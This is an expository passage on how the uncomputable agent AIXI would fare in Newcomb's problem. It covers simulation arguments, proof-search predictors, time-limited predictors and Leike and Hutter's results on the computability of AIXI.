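A reliable predictor would need such a simulation, because a chooser can base her choice on anything. In Aaronson's example, the chooser's mind wanders to a summer camp, a counselor and a candy bar. She counts 27 letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", and takes one box because 27 is odd. To forecast this, the predictor would have to know which memories would come to her. Aaronson calls this "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it can predict everything else about you. The predictor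 must therefore be running a copy of the chooser, and she cannot tell whether she is the original or the copy. If she is the copy, her choice determines, without backward causation, whether the original finds a million dollars.

Even a small chance of being the copy could give a causal reasoner grounds to take one box. Let s be her probability that she is the copy, and suppose that she cares only about the original's earnings. One-boxing gains the original $1,000,000 if she is the copy and costs the original $1,000 if she is not. It is the better choice when s × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × 1,000, which is true when s is above 1/1001.

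One commenter suggested taking one box in the simulation so that the real chooser could take both. Aaronson replied that the simulated and real choosers are the same person and do the same thing, so the real one also takes one box and finds the million. Choosing at random does not help either. If the chooser takes one box with probability p, and the predictor fills the box with the same probability, her expected payoff is 1,000,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest when p is 1.

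Other commenters doubted that the predictor needs a full copy. One thought it might have to simulate only a small part of the brain, and another that people have too little computing power to base a choice on just anything. Aaronson answered that the predictor must be able to predict the choice and anything the choice might depend on, so it creates another instance of the chooser, at least at the moment of choice. One commenter suggested that if this solution became famous, the predictor could simply check whether the chooser knew and accepted it. Aaronson returned to the argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), where he calls it the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him.

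### If no computer can run the simulation

If predicting AIXI's choice required a copy of AIXI, no computable predictor could predict that choice reliably, and AIXI could not be a simulation inside such a predictor.

But the argument that a predictor needs a copy of the chooser does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI cannot decide in an arbitrary way, such as by counting letters. It takes whichever action has the higher expected reward, and Hutter suggests a fixed rule for breaking ties. The advocate of two-boxing had in mind a proof about that one comparison. Such a proof is not a copy of AIXI in Aaronson's sense, because it does not predict the rest of AIXI's behavior. Finding such a proof is more like checking whether a human chooser accepts a famous argument.

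Even if the predictor could run AIXI, AIXI could not reason as Aaronson's chooser does. The advocate of two-boxing remarked that AIXI does not identify itself with the AIXI formula, whether the formula is running in the robot that picks the boxes or inside the predictor. There could be an environment program in which AIXI's action serves only as the output of the predictor's simulation. But AIXI maximizes its own reward, and in this program it would receive whatever the simulation returned, while someone else collected the money from the real boxes. If the simulation ended as soon as it produced a choice, both actions would earn AIXI nothing.

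Aaronson's argument suggests a more natural way to write an action-linked program. The program can use AIXI's action twice, once as the result of the predictor's simulation and once as the choice in the room. The box is then full if AIXI one-boxes and empty if it two-boxes, without backward causation. The program is computable even though AIXI is not, because it takes the action as input instead of calculating it.

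A program that pays $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing also gives the right expected payoff when AIXI's choice is random. If AIXI one-boxes with probability p, the expected payoff is the same as in Aaronson's coin-flip case, even though, as Hoang described, no environment program can respond to AIXI's policy.

If AIXI has seen the predictor forecast other players' choices by running copies of them, the action-linked program may need little or no extra code. It could use a single routine to work out a player's choice, both for the forecast and for what happens in the room. For AIXI, the routine would return the action that the program reads. A fixed-contents program would need a special case instead, because it would have to make AIXI's forecast in some other way. A computable predictor would in fact have to use another method for AIXI, so the action-linked program would be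 wrong about how the forecast was made, even if it were right about what was in the box.

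## The case that the standard problem no longer exists

Some participants in the forum debate doubted that AIXI could face Newcomb's problem at all. In the usual story, the predictor can simulate the chooser. For example, when the researcher Vanessa Kosoy explains the problem on the podcast AXRP (2021), the predictor, Omega, is either very smart or has a huge computer. But if the chooser is AIXI and the predictor is an ordinary computer, only AIXI can simulate the other.

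### Foreseeing the predictor's mistakes

One participant pointed out that people usually assume, without saying so, that the agent cannot foresee any mistakes the predictor makes. This may be false when the predictor is computable and the agent is not. AIXI might work out that the predictor is about to misjudge it, and then two-boxing would be its best choice.

The assumption matters because a track record describes a group of players, and one player may know more about her own case. Suppose the predictor is right about 99 players in every 100. A player who knows nothing else can be 99% confident that it is right about her, whichever choice she makes. But if she has worked out that the predictor forecast one-boxing, the 99% no longer applies to her, because she is certain that the forecast will be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both.

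By Lewis's condition, one-boxing is worth more to an evidential reasoner only if the average of her confidence that the forecast is correct given two-boxing (A) and given one-boxing (B) is more than 0.5005. If she thinks the probability that one-boxing was forecast is c whatever she does, then B is c and A is 1 − c, so the average is 0.5. This includes the cases where she knows the forecast, and c is 1 or 0. She is therefore in Lewis's "non-problem" and should take both boxes, however good the predictor's record is.

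If AIXI knows whether the opaque box is full or empty, it takes both boxes either way, so the only mistake by the predictor that it can foresee is a forecast that it will take one box. That mistake earns AIXI $1,001,000. A predictor might make it by running a rough approximation of AIXI's formula and stopping while the approximation still favored one box. AIXI could run the same approximation, stop at the same point, and learn that the box was full.

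Another participant thought that people on the forum exaggerated what an agent like AIXI could learn. Such an agent could not work out from gigabytes of webcam footage where raindrops would land on his roof hours later, or how he would build a predictor, because unlimited computing power does not supply missing data. One way to supply much of that data, raised in the debate, is to show AIXI the predictor's source code before it chooses.

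Even then, AIXI would have to be extremely sure of the forecast. Suppose fixed-contents programs with an empty box have 99% of the weight and action-linked programs have the other 1%. One-boxing is then worth $10,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so AIXI takes one box even though it is 99% sure the box is empty regardless of what AIXI chooses. It takes both only if the action-linked programs have less than a thousandth of the weight, which is also what the case for two-boxing requires. The third view is therefore subject to the same dispute over those programs.

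### A predictor with a time limit

One participant suspected that the vague description of Omega was hiding assumptions or even contradictions, so he proposed a definite mechanism, "Conservative Finite Omega". This predictor obtains the agent's source code and simulates it for a long but limited time. It puts the million in the box only if the simulation establishes that the agent will one-box. For an agent that does not choose at random, there are four possible outcomes:

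| Result of the simulation | Opaque box | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | Full | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Agent two-boxes | Empty | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| No result in time | Empty | One-boxing | $0 |
| No result in time | Empty | Two-boxing | $1,000 |

No agent leaves with $1,001,000, because the predictor never fills the box on a guess.

Suppose that the predictor runs for at most a trillion steps and that AIXI has an accurate model of it. To simulate AIXI, the predictor must reproduce AIXI's calculation of what the predictor does in those trillion steps. That calculation contains another simulation of AIXI, which contains another calculation of the predictor, and so on, so the predictor runs out of time. AIXI avoids this regress because the predictor's program stops after a trillion steps and AIXI's formula uses the result. AIXI concludes that the opaque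 box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

Even without the regress, the predictor would probably run out of time on environment programs that never finish. A longer limit would not solve this in general, because Leike and Hutter prove that even finding a nearly optimal policy is undecidable in the broad class of environments they consider, meaning no program can do it in every case. A less cautious predictor could use what *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) calls an "anytime" algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever someone stops it, but the predictor could not tell whether that answer was nearly right.

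Conservative Finite Omega poses Newcomb's problem to a simple program, because it finishes the simulation and fills the box exactly when the program one-boxes. AIXI doesn't face the same problem, because although the empty box matches its choice to two-box, the predictor would have left the box empty even if AIXI's formula had yielded one-boxing. AIXI's payoff depends on the predictor's default rule. If the predictor filled the box unless it had established that AIXI would two-box, AIXI would foresee a full box, take both boxes and collect $1,001,000.

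The participant who proposed this predictor said that AIXI could be seen as penalized for being too smart. He suggested that an even smarter agent would add a line to the start of its own source code that makes it one-box in situations like this. The simulation would reach that line almost at once. AIXI cannot do this because, by definition, it affects the world only through its actions, not through the text of its formula.

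The advocate of two-boxing did not blame AIXI for losing to such a limited predictor. He proposed a better predictor, described earlier, that reasons about AIXI's formula instead of running it. If its reasoning is sound, it makes no mistake for AIXI to foresee. But AIXI can still foresee the predictor's forecast, and that is enough to bring Lewis's average down to 0.5.

### When the agent simulates the predictor

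In April 2010, Gary Drescher described a problem in which the agent knows the forecast and the forecast is correct. He called it "agent simulates predictor" and distilled it from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Wei Dai and others had discussed. His predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, not on a detailed simulation of the agent. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely.

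Drescher's agent follows updateless decision theory. Roughly, it considers what would happen if its program returned each answer, and in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem this leads it to take one box. Here it first simulates the predictor and learns the forecast. The agent now assigns the forecast probability 1, and supposing that its program returns a different answer doesn't change that. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so it leaves the opaque box empty. Both have correct beliefs, and the agent gets $1,000. It would have done better with a different decision theory if the predictor could deduce that an agent with that theory would one-box.

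The problem is consistent, although one reader objected that it contradicts itself because the forecast depends on the agent's choice, yet the agent treats the forecast as settled when choosing. An agent that knows the forecast can respond to it in four ways: always one-box, always two-box, do what was forecast, or do the opposite. Only the last makes a correct forecast impossible. An agent that wants money and regards the boxes' contents as settled will always two-box, so a forecast of two-boxing is correct.

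Another reader's objection comes closer to the view that the standard problem no longer exists. The reader defined a strategy as a rule for turning observations into decisions, and a world as something that takes a strategy and returns an outcome. A decision theory takes a world and selects a strategy. The predictor is part of the world, so it may examine the agent's strategy but not the theory that selected it. Drescher's predictor examines the theory, so the reader concluded that the problem was ill-posed. AIXI's framework is even stricter, because an environment program receives only actions. This limits what AIXI's hypotheses can describe, but a real predictor could still study AIXI's formula.

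The closest familiar case is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that taking both boxes is rational in that case because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. Someone who has calculated the contents with certainty seems to be in much the same position as someone who can see them. AIXI, however, can rule out action-linked programs only by seeing the money.

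### Slepnev's formal version

Vladimir Slepnev turned Drescher's problem into a contest between two searches for proofs. The agent generates every proof up to some length M and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. The predictor generates every proof up to length N, which is much smaller than M, and if it finds a proof of what the agent will do, it fills or empties the box accordingly. The predictor also has an extra axiom, which states that the agent's proof system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. The predictor can then reason as follows:

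1. The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will find a proof that the opaque box contains X dollars, for some X.
2. It will therefore find proofs that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + 1,000.
3. It will one-box only if it also finds a proof that one-boxing pays more than X + 1,000.
4. If it did one-box, its proof system would give two different payoffs for the action it actually took, and so would be inconsistent. The extra axiom rules this out.
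5. The agent will therefore two-box, and the box should be empty.

Short proofs are enough for the predictor because it never has to work out X. Its reasoning resembles the argument a predictor could use about AIXI's formula.

One reader thought the predictor's extra axiom might give it an unfair advantage. If the agent had a matching axiom about the predictor's proof system, both systems would be inconsistent. Without its extra axiom, the predictor could not prove what a consistent agent would do. So in this model, only the predictor can trust the other side's reasoning.

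### When the agent can trust the predictor

The forum post "Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor", which LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists among the posts on this problem, compares the case where the agent can trust the predictor with the case where the predictor can trust the agent. It uses two standard axiom systems. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a set of axioms for the whole numbers. ZFC is the usual set of axioms for set theory, and mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics from it. ZFC is stronger and proves that PA is sound, which means that whatever PA proves about numbers is true. PA cannot prove its own consistency, let alone that of ZFC.

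In the first case, the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses PA. The predictor searches through PA proofs, with no limit on length, until it finds a proof that the agent will one-box or a proof that it will two-box. The agent searches ZFC proofs only up to length N. It looks first for a proof that an action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof, or both boxes if it finds none.

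The agent can prove in ZFC that it one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it one-boxes. If it does one-box, its calculation is finite, so writing out each step gives a proof in PA. Conversely, if PA proves that the agent one-boxes, then it does, because PA is sound. The agent therefore knows that the forecast will match its choice, although it has not worked out what the forecast is.

So one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent will not find a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. Such a proof would make the agent two-box, the predictor would then leave the box empty, and the proof would be wrong about the payoff. The agent therefore first finds the proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. The agent takes one box, PA proves that it does, and the predictor fills the box.

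The second case swaps the axiom systems and the limits, so the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N and the agent searches all PA proofs. The agent can write out the predictor's finite search in PA and so learn the forecast. But it cannot prove in PA that ZFC's conclusions about its behavior are true, so it has no proof that the forecast would have matched a different choice. If the forecast is one-boxing, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If the forecast is two-boxing, it proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better. The agent takes both boxes either way. The predictor can prove this quickly in ZFC, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

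A commenter noted that this agent does not know whether the predictor's axioms are consistent, so perhaps it is right to two-box. But he still worried that the agent could prove that one-boxing would pay nothing and not that it would pay a million.

Taken literally, the second agent is not an ordinary program, because it has to finish searching for a proof of $1,001,000 before it settles for $1,000, and a search through infinitely many proofs never ends if no such proof exists. The agent needs either a search limit far beyond N or a device that solves the halting problem. With such a device it would be uncomputable, as AIXI is, but an ordinary computer would still predict its choice correctly, so uncomputability does not by itself make an agent unpredictable.

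The two cases also separate trust in the predictor from computing power. The one-boxing agent has less computing power than its predictor but stronger axioms, so it can prove that the predictor is right about it. The two-boxing agent has more computing power but no such proof. AIXI has no axioms from which to prove that a predictor is reliable. Its closest equivalent to trust is the weight it gives to action-linked programs, and more computing power does not by itself increase that weight.

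Another suggestion on the forum was that a powerful agent could decide early, using only a small part of its computing time and without simulating the predictor. A weaker predictor could then follow the agent's reasoning far enough to see the decision. This does not work for AIXI because its choice depends on the complete sum over programs, so its formula has no early stage at which it could commit.

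### Must the predictor be more complex than the agent?

In another thread, a commenter argued that no agent can choose rationally in Newcomb's problem if ordinary computers can simulate both the agent and the predictor. His argument used algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A predictor that simulates the agent contains the agent's program and a rule for filling the box, so it must be slightly more complex than the agent. But he said the agent must simulate the predictor to choose rationally, so the agent must be the more complex of the two. He argued that even AIXI could never guess the predictor's program, because the program would be more complex than AIXI, and that if an optimal agent could not guess it, no other agent could.

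The argument fails for AIXI at the first step. No program computes AIXI's choices, so there is no shortest such program whose length we could compare with the predictor's.

It also fails for ordinary programs, because a program can simulate another that is far more complex. As someone replied, a short program can run every possible program on every possible input, given enough time. Similarly, AIXI's formula takes up only a few lines but covers computable predictors of any length. AIXI gives longer predictors less initial weight, so it may need more evidence to identify them. The same person also questioned whether a rational choice requires a simulation at all, since someone can rationally stay away from a hungry tiger without knowing how its brain identifies her as food.

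The rest of the objection concerns running time. Two programs that each try to simulate the other in full will never finish, whichever is more complex. An agent with limited time also has trouble representing a world that contains a simulation of itself. AIXItl, the computable variant of AIXI, needs far more steps to choose an action than it allows any of its hypotheses. A program that simulated a predictor running AIXItl step by step would exceed that limit, so it could not be a hypothesis. AIXItl could still consider a short action-linked program that returned the right payoffs without simulating the predictor. AIXI has no time limit, so a computable predictor is never too slow for it to consider.

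### Are the two sides playing different games?

The arguments so far concern a particular chooser. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, argue that the problem is not properly posed for anyone. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist, and claim that the two are playing different games. Let y be the choice and g the forecast. There are two ways to break down their joint probability:

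Fearful: P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

Realist: P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

In Fearful's game, the predictor sets P(g | y), the probability of forecast g given choice y, and the player sets P(y). If the predictor makes the forecast always match the choice, the player should take one box. In Realist's game, the predictor sets P(g) and the player sets P(y | g), but she must make it the same for both forecasts because she does not know which one the predictor made. Two-boxing then pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever P(g) is.

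Wolpert and Benford prove that a player cannot in general play both games at once. Realist's game requires her choice to be independent of the forecast. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time for either choice, and the player chooses by tossing a fair coin. When the forecast is one-boxing, she takes one box 90% of the time, not 50%, so her choice depends on the forecast. The same conflict arises for any accuracy above one half, unless the player is certain to make one of the choices. Wolpert and Benford infer that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox. They are right about the conflict between the games, but accuracy still affects what Fearful should do. If it were 0.5003, below Lewis's threshold, Fearful should take both boxes, as Realist does.

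Wolpert and Benford's account of the two-boxer is also open to question. A causal decision theorist does not have to claim that choices and forecasts are statistically independent. She can accept that the forecast matches the choice 90% of the time and still take both boxes, because she thinks changing her choice would not change the forecast. Wolpert and Benford set causation aside as controversial, but it is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.

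For AIXI, Realist's game corresponds roughly to a fixed-contents program and Fearful's to an action-linked program. AIXI plays one game but is unsure which, so it weighs each game's payoffs by how likely it considers that game. Its formula therefore gives a definite answer, which depends on the starting weights, even where Wolpert and Benford say the question has none.

AIXI may also break a rule of Realist's game. Wolpert and Benford stipulate that the player does not know the forecast when she chooses, but an AIXI that has worked out the forecast could make its choice depend on it. This does not help AIXI if it regards the boxes' contents as settled, because two-boxing is then the better response to either forecast. Realist's advice therefore still holds, though not for the reason Wolpert and Benford give.

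If AIXI is certain to take both boxes and the predictor is certain to forecast it, the two games no longer conflict. The choice is independent of the forecast, because neither ever varies, and the forecast is always right. Fearful and Realist would disagree only about what AIXI would have found in the opaque box if it had taken that box alone. Since AIXI never does, P(g | y) is undefined for that choice.

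## How well a computable predictor can forecast AIXI

Forecasting AIXI could mean any of three tasks of very different difficulty. The hardest is to write a program that computes AIXI's choice from every possible history. An easier one is to write a program whose successive guesses approach AIXI's choice. Newcomb's problem requires only the third, which is to predict one choice correctly, from one history, before AIXI acts.

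No program can do the first. A program can do much of the second, but it cannot determine when its guesses have become reliable. A program can do the third, since one of two very short programs prints the right answer, but the predictor also needs some reason to trust that answer.

### Levels of uncomputability

Logicians classify uncomputable problems with the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks yes-or-no questions by how many unbounded searches they involve. "Does this program ever stop?" involves one search, for a number of steps after which the program has stopped. If an ordinary program can check each k, questions of the form "is there a k such that..." belong to the level Σ₁, and questions of the form "is it true for every k that..." belong to Π₁. "Does this program stop on every input?" belongs to the harder level Π₂, because it asks whether, for every input, there is a number of steps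 after which the program has stopped.

The computable questions are those in both Σ₁ and Π₁, and they form the class Δ₁. The next class up, Δ₂, contains the limit computable questions. For these, a program can keep revising its guess until it settles on the right answer, but it doesn't signal when it has settled. Δ₂ is the highest level at which an ordinary computer can do this. For Δ₃, the program would also need a device that solves the halting problem.

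Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, place several agents in this hierarchy. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and call a policy epsilon-optimal if, from every history, its expected reward is less than epsilon below the best possible. Their main results are:

| Agent | Exact choice | Epsilon-optimal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
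| AIXI, counting every reward | In Δ₃; at least as hard as the halting problem | Limit computable; at least as hard as the halting problem |
| AIXI, counting only rewards in histories that never end | In Δ₄; not limit computable | In Δ₃; not limit computable |

(The lower bounds for AIXI in the table are for specially chosen universal machines. That AIXI is not computable holds for all of them.)

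The last row is the older definition of AIXI for an infinite future. Suppose one action pays 1 and then the environment stops producing percepts, while another pays almost nothing but the environment continues forever. Under the older definition, AIXI takes the second action, because the reward of 1 doesn't count if the history ends. In Newcomb's problem, it would likewise ignore any program that paid out the million and then stopped. Leike and Hutter therefore prefer the definition in the middle row, which counts every reward the agent receives.

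They show that an epsilon-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable. They also say that AIXI itself is not, but they prove this only for the older definition of AIXI. For the definition they prefer, they show that AIXI's exact choice is in Δ₃ and at least as hard to compute as the halting problem, which leaves open whether it is limit computable. They do prove that an agent of the same kind is not limit computable in one specially designed environment, which illustrates the obstacle.

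### Why ties cause trouble

In that environment, the agent chooses between two actions. The first gives the maximum reward forever if every program on a certain infinite list eventually stops, and a little less in expectation if any of them runs forever. The second always gives the maximum reward forever. The agent breaks ties by taking the first action.

The agent therefore takes the first action only if every program on the list stops, which is a Π₂ question. Programs further down the list matter less, so a single program that runs forever could make the first action only very slightly worse. Someone who estimates the two actions' values ever more closely therefore cannot tell an exact tie from a very small difference. Choosing between tied actions is easy, as Leike and Hutter point out, but finding out that they are tied is hard.

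An epsilon-optimal policy avoids this difficulty because it can take either of two actions whose values are tied or nearly tied. It estimates the value of each action to within half of epsilon and takes the action with the highest estimate.

In Newcomb's problem, AIXI's two choices are tied only if action-linked programs have exactly a thousandth of the weight. That would be a remarkable coincidence unless someone had built the universal machine to produce it. If there is no tie, a predictor that keeps improving its estimates of the two expected payoffs will eventually keep them in the right order and settle on AIXI's actual choice. Near-ties are a more serious problem for this predictor than exact ties.

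### The size of the margin

An epsilon-optimal policy may choose differently from AIXI wherever the expected values of AIXI's two options differ by less than epsilon. A predictor that computes such a policy therefore needs the difference in expected value between one-boxing and two-boxing.

Suppose that the boxes are AIXI's last decision and that only fixed-contents programs have any weight. Two-boxing is then worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing. If the largest possible payoff, $1,001,000, counts as a reward of 1, the difference is 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.000999. An epsilon-optimal policy with epsilon below this difference must take both boxes, because one-boxing would fall short of the best expected reward by more than epsilon. The predictor can therefore use such a policy in place of AIXI to predict AIXI's choice.

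The margin changes when action-linked programs have some of the weight. Let λ again be their share. Subtracting the expected payoff of two-boxing from that of one-boxing gives:

1,000,000 × λ − 1,000

| Share of action-linked programs (λ) | Better choice | Margin in dollars | Margin on the reward scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two-boxing | 1,000 | 0.000999 |
| 0.0005 | Two-boxing | 500 | 0.0005 |
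| 0.00099 | Two-boxing | 10 | 0.00001 |
| 0.001 | Tie | 0 | 0 |
| 0.00101 | One-boxing | 10 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | One-boxing | 9,000 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | One-boxing | 499,000 | 0.4985 |

Two-boxing can beat one-boxing by at most about a thousandth of the reward scale, whereas one-boxing can beat two-boxing by nearly the whole scale. An epsilon of 0.01 would be enough to forecast an AIXI that is half convinced its choice determines the contents, but not one that is sure the contents are fixed, because both choices would then be within epsilon of the best.

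Near the threshold, no epsilon chosen in advance is certain to be small enough. Leike and Hutter note that epsilon can shrink over time at any computable rate, so that the policy's value approaches AIXI's. But a predictor that does not know λ cannot tell whether epsilon has fallen below the margin for this choice.

The margin is also smaller if AIXI can still earn rewards after it chooses. If the choice takes up one of 100 remaining cycles that count equally, the $1,000 is about 0.00001 of the total reward at stake.

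### Answering by a deadline

Epsilon-optimal AIXI is limit computable but not, in general, computable, so even if epsilon is very small, the predictor's estimates may still be wrong when it has to fill the box.

To see how this happens, let F, E and L again be the weights of the programs with a full box, an empty box and action-linked contents. AIXI takes one box if 999 × L is greater than F + E. The predictor runs the programs in parallel and adds the weight of each one that finishes to the right total. Both sides of the comparison can only grow, and the lead can change more than once. In units too small to matter here, a run might go as follows:

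| Stage | F + E | L | 999 × L | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 900 | 0.5 | 499.5 | Two-boxing |
| Another action-linked program finishes | 900 | 1 | 999 | One-boxing |
| Another fixed-contents program finishes | 1,100 | 1 | 999 | Two-boxing |

A predictor that must decide during the second stage would fill the box, and AIXI would take both boxes. Waiting longer would have corrected this mistake, but after the third stage the predictor is no better able to tell whether more programs will finish.

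No program can compute, for every history, a deadline long enough for the estimates to give AIXI's choice. Such a program could run the estimates until the deadline and output that choice, which would make AIXI computable. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable for every choice of universal machine.

Forecasting AIXI can require solving the halting problem even when one action is better by a wide margin. There is a universal machine for which, after certain histories, one action gives half the maximum reward forever. The other gives the full reward forever if a given program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The machine gives this environment so much weight that the better action is always ahead by at least 1/8, more than 100 times the largest margin for two-boxing. A predictor that was right in every such case could be used to decide whether any given program halts, which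 no computable predictor can do.

Knowing what AIXI believes would help the predictor. The first row of the earlier table shows that an agent's choice is computable, to any accuracy, once its environment is known and computable. Suppose a predictor has proved that one fixed-contents program has 99.95% of AIXI's weight. The other programs have only 0.05%, so the predictor can conclude without examining them that λ is at most 0.0005 and AIXI takes both boxes. If it has proved only that the one program has 99.8%, the remaining 0.2% could be enough to make AIXI take one box. The predictor needs a proof of either figure because the programs that haven't finished running might have more weight than those that have.

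### Approximations that need not agree

A predictor with a deadline has to replace AIXI's weights with a computable substitute, and different engineers might choose different ones. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that even good substitutes need not come to agree as AIXI's history grows longer. His argument is about Solomonoff's method of predicting sequences, from which Hutter developed AIXI.

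Two standard criticisms of Solomonoff prediction are that its predictions depend on the choice of universal machine and that nobody can compute them. Defenders answer the first by noting that the predictions for different machines almost surely converge as data accumulate, and the second by noting that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these answers conflict, because the approximations do not have to converge.

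He relies on an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable method that gives a probability for the next bit of a sequence, a program can generate a sequence that the method predicts badly. The sequence starts with 0. At each later step, the program runs the method and writes the bit to which the method gives the lower probability, or 0 if the probabilities are equal. The method therefore never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. After 20 further bits, it has given the sequence so far a probability of at most about one in a million, and this probability approaches zero as the sequence grows.

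For every computable approximation, there is therefore a computable pattern that it cannot learn, whereas Solomonoff's own method can learn all computable patterns. Two approximations may fail to learn different patterns, and each may then give a positive probability to a sequence that the other gives probability zero. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showing that if one method gives a positive probability to something that the other rules out, it must also give a positive probability to the two moving toward complete disagreement as they receive the same data.

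One could object that an approximation is only a tool for reporting probabilities that someone already has. Neth replies that a physical agent probably cannot have uncomputable probabilities. His reply is weaker for a predictor, which only needs to report AIXI's probabilities, because AIXI has them by definition. Given unlimited time on one history, any correct procedure would approach the same values. But a predictor that must answer by a computable deadline in every game is using a fixed computable method, so Neth's argument applies to it.

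Suppose AIXI watches 1,000 players whose choices happen to follow the pattern that the predictor's method cannot learn. AIXI may become nearly certain of each choice before it is made, while the predictor's model of AIXI still gives each option a probability of one half. The predictor would then be badly wrong about AIXI's beliefs.

A computable substitute for AIXI might still predict correctly which boxes AIXI takes. AIXI's choice depends only on λ, and the other players' choices do not change the ratio between the weights of two programs that differ only in a clause about AIXI's own game. A substitute that preserved this ratio could predict AIXI's choice correctly even if it misjudged much else, but a substitute built on a different universal machine might not preserve the ratio.

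### A game that pays for defying the forecast

Leike and Hutter use a game that rewards an agent for being unpredictable to prove that AIXI is uncomputable. In each cycle, a forecaster predicts the agent's action. The agent earns nothing until it does something the forecaster didn't predict, and from then on it earns the maximum reward in every cycle.

Suppose that some program could compute AIXI's choices. The proof then runs as follows:

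1. The forecaster runs this program and is always right, so AIXI never earns anything.
2. The whole game is now a computable environment. It is therefore among AIXI's hypotheses, with some fixed weight w above zero.
3. AIXI becomes ever better at predicting what will happen if it follows its own policy, so its expected reward falls toward zero. At some point it falls below w.
4. By AIXI's own estimate, defying the forecast is worth at least w, because a hypothesis with that weight promises the maximum reward for it.
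5. AIXI therefore defies the forecast, which contradicts the first step.

The same reasoning applies to any computable forecaster, including one that approximates AIXI and stops at a deadline. Such a forecaster can exist without contradiction, but AIXI will eventually do something the forecaster did not predict. This could take a very long time. If the game takes 100 bits to describe, w is about 2^(−100), and the proof sets no limit on how many cycles pass before AIXI's expected reward falls that low.

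Once AIXI has learned how the forecaster works, no forecast in this game can be right, because AIXI works out which action is forecast and takes the other. In Newcomb's problem, however, if AIXI regards the boxes' contents as settled, the forecast "two boxes" remains right even after AIXI has worked it out.

A side bet could turn the second game into the first. Suppose someone offers AIXI a prize for proving the predictor wrong. If the predictor forecast one-boxing, AIXI would take both boxes anyway and also collect the prize. If it forecast two-boxing, AIXI could either take both boxes for $1,000 or take only the empty box and collect the prize. With a prize of more than $1,000, AIXI would defy either forecast, so a predictor that it could simulate would always be wrong.

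### Who finishes calculating first?

Philosophers discussed this kind of game before Nozick published Newcomb's problem. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Scriven argued that some human choices are unpredictable in principle. He called a chooser "contrapredictive" if she gains more from surprising the predictor than she could lose by taking a less attractive option.

Such a chooser could toss a coin, which would limit the predictor to being right half the time on average if she has two options. But if she has all the predictor's data and enough time to calculate, she can do better by copying the predictor's reasoning to work out the forecast and then doing something else. If she wins $1 each time she surprises the predictor, tossing a coin earns her an average of 50 cents a round, while this method earns the full dollar. Scriven concluded that the predictor's data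 must imply either a false forecast or none at all. Reversing the forecast at the last moment would not help the predictor, because the chooser would copy that step too.

AIXI is not contrapredictive in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, since defying a forecast of two-boxing costs it $1,000. Scriven's conclusion therefore does not apply. The forecast "two boxes" is more like the election forecasts in the economist Herbert Simon's work, which Scriven discusses. Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish an exact forecast that stays correct after voters react to it. Scriven accepted this result but noted that it can fail when the reaction is abrupt. For example, some of a candidate's supporters might switch sides as soon as a poll puts her above 50%.

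Scriven also excluded lucky guesses, because a guess gives the predictor no grounds for confidence. By this standard, a program that only prints "two boxes" does not predict AIXI, even if it is right. A trial period could justify confidence in an unexplained method, but the chooser might then learn of the method's success and use that information.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven had tacitly assumed that the predictor and the chooser could both finish their calculations in the same contest. (This is the David Lewis who later wrote about Newcomb's problem.) Scriven's argument needs the predictor to have enough computing power to finish its forecast, or its failure would show only that it was too weak, and the chooser to have enough to finish copying that forecast, or she could not defy it. But the more one side calculates, the more the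 other has to calculate to keep up, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that both could finish.

They thought the premise was easy to miss because a similar claim is true. For any given chooser, some predictor could calculate enough to forecast her, and for any given predictor, some chooser could calculate enough to escape it. It doesn't follow that the same predictor and chooser could each out-calculate the other. The predictor forecasts correctly if it alone finishes its calculation, and can only guess if it doesn't finish.

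Lewis and Richardson also considered a chooser with no limit on how much she can calculate, who postpones her choice until she has either copied the forecast or found that the predictor cannot finish. They agreed that no finite predictor could forecast her choice. But if a chooser could be unlimited, so could a predictor. If either one ever finished, the other could eventually finish too, and they thought it impossible for both to finish. So both would have to calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson denied is possible even in principle.

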